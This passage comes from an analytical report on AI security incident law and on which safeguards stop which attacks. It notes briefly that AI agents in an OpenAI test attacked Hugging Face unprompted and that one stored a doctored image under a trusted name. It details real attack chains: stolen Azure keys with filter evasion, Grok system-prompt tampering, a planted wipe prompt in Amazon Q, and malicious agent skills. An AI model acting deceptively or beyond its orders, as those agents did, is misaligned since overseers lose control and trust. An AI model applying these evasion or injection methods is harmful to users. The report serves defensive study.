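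The code's security commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights, and it does not apply to a closed model that is less capable than a model anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free model, but less sense for tampering, because customers of the weaker closed model still depend on its weights being genuine. Its safety commitment continues to apply to open models and takes into account how a model is released. Developers therefore have to consider that people will retrain downloaded copies, although no known technique reliably stops them from removing refusals.

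### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This wording covers both tampering and theft, unlike RAND's security levels. But it sets no minimum standard, so a developer could comply by describing modest protections and following them.

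The law doesn't define "unreleased". A model still in training clearly qualifies. A closed model already on sale probably does too, because its weights haven't been released, though a developer could argue otherwise.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds:

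- Someone accesses, modifies or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
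- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior are exempt.

Because of the injury condition, a developer would not have to report the theft of its best model's complete weights under this law. If someone used the stolen copy to kill a person a year later, the developer would have to connect the death to the theft before it knew it had to report. This is hard to reconcile with the legislature's finding that authorities need prompt information about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

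The condition does exclude trivial cases. An employee who opens the wrong folder has accessed weights without permission, and an office that received thousands of such reports might overlook a serious one. The legislature could have prevented this by requiring reports only of successful thefts and deliberate tampering.

California's law excludes harmful information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its chatbot's weak guardrails by pointing to another chatbot's. The proposed severity scales for jailbreaks handle this less well, because a careless developer can lower everyone's scores by making the same information available.

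New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident and has the same rule about unreleased weights. It gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but neither deadline applies to a weight theft that injures nobody. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

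### Federal rules

The government does not enforce the federal rule that deals most directly with model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 requires a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to a summary on JD Supra. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule exempts open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. The rule also sets security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule "remains legally in effect" until the department formally withdraws it.

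Both this rule and the EU code use the best open-weight model as a baseline. As open models improve, more closed models fall below it, without any change in how well their developers protect them.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not require anyone to report a theft, a poisoned model or a jailbreak.

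The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, which it defines as protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks. Yet the order selects models by how well they can attack other people's computers, so it would cover a model with excellent hacking skills and well-protected weights but not one with weak skills and badly protected weights. The order's planned clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. That suits ordinary vulnerabilities, but many jailbreaks and prompt injections have no patch to distribute.

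Nobody outside a limited group can check how the voluntary framework works. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework, which left its coverage unclear. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that it exempts American open-weight models. If so, the exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can still restrict a closed model after release but can't recall published weights.

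The texts differ in what they cover and in what has to happen before a developer must act.

| Text | What it covers | What triggers a duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Attacks on high-risk systems through data, weights, inputs and other vulnerabilities | Providing a high-risk system; no harm needed | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Infrastructure and weights under security; jailbreaks and retraining under safety | Signing the code; for reports, serious harm or a serious breach | Voluntary |
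| California's SB 53 | Weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm | For a published framework, size; for most reports, injury or catastrophe | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53, with a shorter deadline | Starts January 2027 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Weights of the most powerful closed models | Export or transfer; no harm needed | In effect but not enforced |
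| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | None for developers | Voluntary framework, unpublished |

### Three cases under California's definition

The Hugging Face intrusion appears not to trigger SB 53's reporting duty, which would fall on OpenAI as the developer. AI agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, which seems like the kind of event the law was written for, but they took no frontier model's weights, nobody was injured, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion.

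The remaining category is deception. On OpenAI's own systems, one agent stored a doctored software image under a trusted name, which might count as a deceptive technique. The exemption for tests may not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the agent had subverted its controls and whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. A report might therefore have been required because of what the agent did to OpenAI, not because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

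The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview falls outside the definition more clearly. The Discord group could send the model prompts but did not obtain its weights, and nobody was hurt. The law mentions unauthorised access to weights but not to a model's answers, even when the developer has restricted the model because of what people could do with those answers.

A universal jailbreak, like the one the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.5, is not reportable when someone discovers it, because it changes no weights and it is the user who deceives, not the model. Its use in a crime might not be reportable either. If a jailbroken model helped someone make a poison that killed five people, the death toll would be far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A prosecutor could call this a loss of control, which the law does not define, but the model would have been doing what its user asked.

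New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition of "safety incidents". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists among them theft of weights, "unauthorized use of a frontier model", a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event didn't have to injure anyone, but there had to be demonstrable evidence that it had increased the risk of critical harm. New York replaced this version with California's approach in March 2026.

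| Case | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The original RAISE Act | The Commission's reading of EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Only if an agent's deception of OpenAI qualifies | Probably, as a model acting on its own | Probably, if a breach by the model is "related to" it |
| Use of Mythos without permission | No | Yes, if it increased the risk of critical harm | Possibly, if the breach was serious |
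| Discovery of a universal jailbreak | No | Possibly, as a critical failure of controls | Probably not |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, no injury | No | Yes, if it increased the risk of critical harm | Yes, if the breach was serious |

The original definition would have covered more of what matters, but it left much more to developers' judgment. Safety teams find jailbreaks constantly. A cautious company might have reported them all, while another might have decided that none was a critical failure. A shared severity scale would have made such a rule easier to apply.

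### What a report has to contain

Even when a developer must report an incident, the report may not show how the attack worked. California's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's form has the same four items. Neither form has to include what access the attacker had or what fix would prevent a recurrence. An office could receive a report of deaths after unauthorised modification of weights and be unable to tell whether an intruder changed the files or a supplier sold poisoned data.

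Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected advice from 23 experts, explain that forms designed for safety incidents don't suit security incidents, because they describe harm an AI system did to people rather than what an attacker did to the system. For AI agents, they suggest recording which tools and data the agent could use, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and which other agents gave it instructions. Those records would help an investigator distinguish a prompt injection from a stolen credential.

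The logs that the EU requires for high-risk systems would supply some of this evidence, but the rules don't specify how to record tool calls or memory. Operators may also delete the logs after six months, possibly before anyone notices a slow attack. Keeping more detailed logs for longer is risky too, because they can contain customers' private data and describe unrepaired weaknesses. The experts warned that the reporting systems could also become targets.

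## Which safeguard stops which attack, and attacks that combine several

Most safeguards have no effect on most attacks, so an incident report that leaves out the attacker's route is little help in choosing a safeguard. In the table below, "stops" means a measure, carried out well, defeats the usual forms of an attack. "Slows" means it makes the attack rarer, more expensive or less damaging. A dash means it has no effect worth relying on.

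Some column headings are broad. Data auditing includes checking the training data for poisoned data and keeping dangerous material out of it. Customer checks cover verifying who people are and monitoring how they use their accounts. Limited permissions restrict what an access key, employee, program or model can reach or do.

| Attack | Access control and patching | Signing and provenance | Data auditing | Guardrails | Customer checks | Limited permissions | Withholding weights |
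|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host intrusion | Stops | – | – | – | – | Slows | – |
| Stolen access key | Slows | – | – | – | Slows | Slows | – |
| Weight theft | Slows | – | – | – | – | Slows | – |
| Distillation | – | – | – | – | Slows | Slows | – |
| Poisoned data | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | – | Slows | – |
| Malicious model file | Slows | Slows | – | – | – | Slows | – |
| Jailbreak | – | – | Slows | Slows | Slows | – | Slows |
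| Prompt injection | – | – | – | Slows | – | Slows | – |
| Safeguard removal | – | – | Slows | – | Slows | – | Stops |

### Ratings that need explaining

Only two of the 63 ratings are "stops", and both have exceptions. Requiring logins and installing software updates promptly keep out most intruders, but no update existed for the flaws that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Withholding the weights prevents people from retraining a model on their own computers, but a thief could still copy the weights, and customers could retrain the model through a provider that sells fine-tuning without checking what they train.

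Withholding a model's weights doesn't prevent weight theft, since attackers only need to steal weights that aren't public. It doesn't prevent distillation either, because distillation requires only the model's outputs. It does slow jailbreaks, because the provider can filter requests and monitor accounts.

Guardrails get a dash for stolen keys because, although they may refuse some of a thief's requests, the thief can still use the account for everything else, such as ordinary programming. They help a little against poisoned data. An output filter checks an answer regardless of what produced it, so it could block a weapon recipe that a backdoor releases, but it would probably miss subtly insecure code.

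Access control slows poisoning only when the training data is private and the attacker needs an insider to reach it. It cannot keep poisoned data off the open web. Provenance records help only after someone has found the poisoned data. Auditing slows jailbreaks and safeguard removal by reducing the dangerous knowledge an attacker can get from the model. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced this knowledge modestly.

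Customer checks slow safeguard removal only if the person doing it depends on somebody else's computers, either a fine-tuning service or rented hardware.

Limited permissions help against seven of the nine attacks, more than any other measure. They seldom prevent the attacker's first success, but they limit the damage that follows. They do nothing against safeguard removal, because the person who owns the copy of the model sets its permissions. They also do little against a jailbreak in which the answer itself is the harm.

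### The objection from combined attacks

The table treats each attack as if it happened alone. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, argues that sorting attacks by type misses how a failure spreads through connected systems.

Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and advisories from suppliers. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation. A tired operator accepts it, neighbouring parts of the grid come under strain, and other tools reuse the same bad information. An analyst could call parts of this event prompt injection, data poisoning, a supply-chain compromise or deception of the operator. They accept that these labels are useful, but point out that none explains why one corrupted document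 could endanger a grid.

Their example is hypothetical. Three real cases from 2024 and 2025 also crossed from one attack surface to another.

### Storm-2139: stolen keys and evaded filters

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that resold access to AI services through other people's accounts. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make forbidden images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, on the Azure OpenAI Service. Most of the public information comes from Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which gives only one side's allegations.

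The group first attacked infrastructure by taking the keys. Microsoft does not know how the group got all of them, but *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) describes it as collecting exposed credentials from public sources. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish.

The group then set up a relay server that added stolen keys to its users' requests and forwarded the requests to Microsoft. This was still an infrastructure attack. Microsoft restricts the service to customers who meet its criteria, and the relay let other people use the service under those customers' names.

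Evading the filters was an attack on behavior. The service checks prompts and images for harmful content and rewrites some prompts to make them safer. The group's software, de3u, tried to prevent the rewriting and told the user when a filter had rejected a prompt. According to Microsoft, this helped the group work out how to evade the filters. People using de3u made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

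The easiest way to break this attack chain was to secure the keys, 52-character strings that let anyone who holds one use the account it belongs to. For live systems, Microsoft advises customers to log in through its identity service or else replace their keys regularly. But keys were the default for most Azure services when Microsoft filed the complaint, so a customer who changed nothing got the weaker protection. A safer default would have been somewhat less convenient for developers, but customers would not have had to find the advice themselves.

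Microsoft also strengthened its guardrails, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025). That was reasonable, because someone with a legitimate account could have used the same tricks. But stronger guardrails alone would not have been enough. Microsoft identified three people who used the stolen access but did not appear to make anything that broke its content rules, so guardrails would not have stopped them from using other people's accounts.

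The lawsuit deals with the two problems separately. Microsoft brings one claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, over unauthorised access to its computers. It brings another under a copyright law against circumventing technical protections, and counts the filtering software among its protected works. A court order in the case also let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

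On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Nearly two days later, xAI explained that an employee had changed Grok's system prompt at 3:15 a.m. on May 14 to make it give a specific response on a political topic, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, noticed that Grok's answers were nearly identical whatever people asked, and concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response. She was close, but nobody could tell from the answers alone whether someone had edited the prompt, retrained the model or broken into the company.

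The employee attacked infrastructure by using staff access to change Grok's system prompt, which every conversation depends on. This changed Grok's behavior, but nobody had to trick the model, because it is supposed to follow its system prompt. Training Grok to resist jailbreaks would not have helped, and retraining it afterwards would have wasted money when xAI could restore the old prompt.

Ordinary access control would not have kept the employee out either. The simplest safeguard would have been to make it technically impossible for one person to publish a new prompt alone. xAI already had a review process, but the employee "circumvented" it, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks to prevent unreviewed changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts so the public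 could inspect them.

Publishing a system prompt can expose a bad change, but only after the change takes effect. In February 2025, users spotted an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation. The company evidently did not fix the weakness that allowed this, because another employee got past review three months later.

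Review has limits too. In July 2025, xAI removed a different instruction after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. A reviewer may therefore misjudge the effect of an instruction and approve it, which would be a failure of testing rather than an attack.

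### The tampered Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI programming assistant for code editors. In July 2025, Amazon distributed a version containing a stranger's instructions to wipe the user's computer. Amazon's cloud division AWS and the security company Zenity have reconstructed the four steps of the attack.

| Step | Surface | What could have broken the chain there |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker proposed a code change, which Amazon's build system ran automatically, and used it to copy a GitHub token from the system's memory | Infrastructure | Not running strangers' proposals automatically |
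| On July 13 the attacker used the token to add code to the extension's repository | Supply chain | A token that could read the repository but not change it |
| On July 17 Amazon released the altered extension as version 1.84.0 | Supply chain | A careful check of the changes before release |
| The added code was meant to start the AI agent with a prompt to delete files and cloud resources | Behavior | Limits on what the developer's own account could delete |

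The token was the easiest place to intervene. AWS admits in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that it gave the token inappropriately broad permissions. In a second bulletin (2025), AWS advises customers to revoke write permission unless they absolutely need it and not to build untrusted contributors' proposals automatically, neither of which requires any knowledge of AI.

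Later defences would have been less certain to work. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* shows that the attacker's code fetched the harmful part only during a production build, which would have hidden it from ordinary tests. The code also started the agent with every tool approved and without asking the user anything, so a confirmation step would not have protected anyone. A signature on the extension would have been valid because Amazon itself released the extension.

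In the prompt, the attacker told the agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The model might have refused, but training it to refuse would have blocked only this use of the attacker's access. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, told The Stack that the attacker could have put a backdoor on the machine of every developer using the affected tools, which would not have involved the model.

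An error in the attacker's code prevented the damage. AWS says the code failed to execute, while Wiz's *CodeBreach* says it ran on users' machines and only its payload failed. Amazon replaced the version after about 31 hours. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater".

Wiz later demonstrated another way to take over AWS repositories through the same build service. AWS (2026) checked its logs, found that nobody else had used this method, and audited its other open-source projects for the same mistake. The problem was in the build system both times, so investigators who treated the Amazon Q incident only as prompt injection would have looked in the wrong place.

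### Sorting the steps of an attack

These cases support a reply to Thapa and colleagues that we should classify the steps of an attack rather than the whole incident. There is no good answer to whether Storm-2139 was a break-in or a jailbreak. There are clear answers to how the group got a key and how it then evaded the filters, and the two steps need different repairs.

Some analysts already work this way. The PromptRiskDB database splits the Amazon Q case into seven steps, including credential access, initial access and execution. It uses the categories of ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Similarly, Yang and colleagues argue that testing should divide an AI agent into infrastructure, tools, agent behavior and model, because each needs a different kind of evidence.

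Sorting the steps also helps a defender choose which one to block. An attacker needs every step to succeed, so the defender can block whichever is easiest. In all three cases that was an early step, before any filter or refusal mattered. Blocking one step helps less when the attacker can easily find a substitute. If Storm-2139 had run out of exposed keys, it might have bought stolen ones, so Microsoft still had reason to improve its filters.

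The reply only partly answers the objection. A list of steps shows how an attacker reached the electricity company's assistant, but not how many other systems rely on its advice or whether anyone has time to intervene. It also doesn't settle who has to act when the steps take place at different companies. In Storm-2139, the customers held the keys, Microsoft chose the default login and ran the filters, and the relay sent its traffic through Cloudflare and stored images on an Amazon server.

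### When one step belongs to two surfaces

An attack is harder to classify when a single act fits two categories. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes an attack in which someone with a stolen ChatGPT login changes the victim's custom instructions, the standing preferences that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. The new instructions make ChatGPT write vulnerable code. ChatGPT lacked protection against unauthorised changes to this setting, so the victim might keep using ChatGPT without noticing anything.

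Changing the setting is both a misuse of an account and an attack on behavior. The victim needs to change the password and delete the instructions. A security team that treated the case as an ordinary stolen login might change only the password, and the assistant would keep producing bad code.

The tools that agents use cause a similar problem. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which it treats as trustworthy. A malicious description can steer the agent even if the tool's code is harmless. Agent skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent, can also carry malicious instructions. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) cites a study that scanned 42,447 skills across several registries. A harmful skill arrives through the supply chain, as a bad software package does, and then acts as a prompt injection.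 It makes sense to both check the publisher's signature and limit the agent's permissions, because neither safeguard is enough by itself.

The distinction is weakest when an agent's behavior gives the attacker access to infrastructure. Suppose a programming agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and runs a command with its user's login. The attacker now controls a program inside the company without having stolen a password or exploited a flaw in the server. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' tools with the same short title as the CSIRO paper, finds that prompt injection often leads to running code and that the attacker usually needs only a way to supply text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats such injections as a way to deliver malware in several stages. It cites, for example, a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let attackers use an injected prompt to run code on the user's machine.

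Elzer and colleagues saw attackers try both routes on their decoy AI servers. Some tried to make the server fetch cloud tokens from internal addresses, and some wrote prompts to get credentials out of the model. Others tried to download models with the refusal behavior already removed. Campaigns often combined these methods.

An attack on an AI agent does not always have to influence the model. In April 2026, Wiz told Amazon about another flaw in the Q extension. If a developer opened a malicious project, SC Media reports, the extension automatically ran commands from its configuration files and could send out cloud credentials. The extension ran the commands itself, without the model having to misread anything, so Amazon could fix the flaw with an ordinary patch, which it released in about three weeks. The attack still looks much like a prompt injection, because a hostile file causes an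 AI tool to leak secrets.

### What attackers prefer

Security staff with limited budgets also need to know which attacks are common. Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise, which are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks optimised against a particular model, and that nobody has yet used these model-specific attacks on a large scale. The studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common, and relatively few real incidents were available to study.

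Verizon (2026) found that 31% of the breaches in its annual report began with a software flaw, and that flaws outranked stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* puts the share for credentials at 13%. These figures cover breaches of every kind between November 2024 and October 2025, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on AI systems.

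The 13% figure counts only breaches that began with a stolen credential. Passwork, which sells a password manager, points out that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. A company that read only the first figure might spend too little on protecting its keys from attackers who get in some other way.

Verizon's researchers attribute the growth in attacks through software flaws more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause*. The security company SpyCloud, summarising Verizon's report, notes that attackers mostly used AI to scale up existing techniques. 44% of the ways AI helped them gain entry related to phishing.

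Most of the prominent incidents of 2026 still fit the older pattern. Intruders at AI developer platforms in October mainly used credentials, build systems and suppliers. Attackers act quickly on stolen access. Lee cites an experiment with decoy AI servers in which the first misuse came nine minutes after a credential leaked.

Supply-chain attacks in 2026 also enabled further attacks. *Checkmarx Attack Chain* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the March attack on the security tool Trivy gave the attackers credentials belonging to Checkmarx, a security company. The attackers used Checkmarx's products to reach further victims in March, April and May. They kept their access for 47 days because Checkmarx had not replaced all of the stolen credentials.

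Jailbreaks are the main exception, as the espionage campaign that used Claude showed. They target the model's behavior, but they are cheap and need no machine-learning expertise. Attackers seem to avoid expense and uncertainty, which would explain why they rarely appear to poison training data. This may change if automated tools make sophisticated attacks on models as easy as sending a phishing email.

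Known incidents are also a biased sample, because an unexpected bill exposes a stolen key, while a backdoor in a model may go unnoticed for years.
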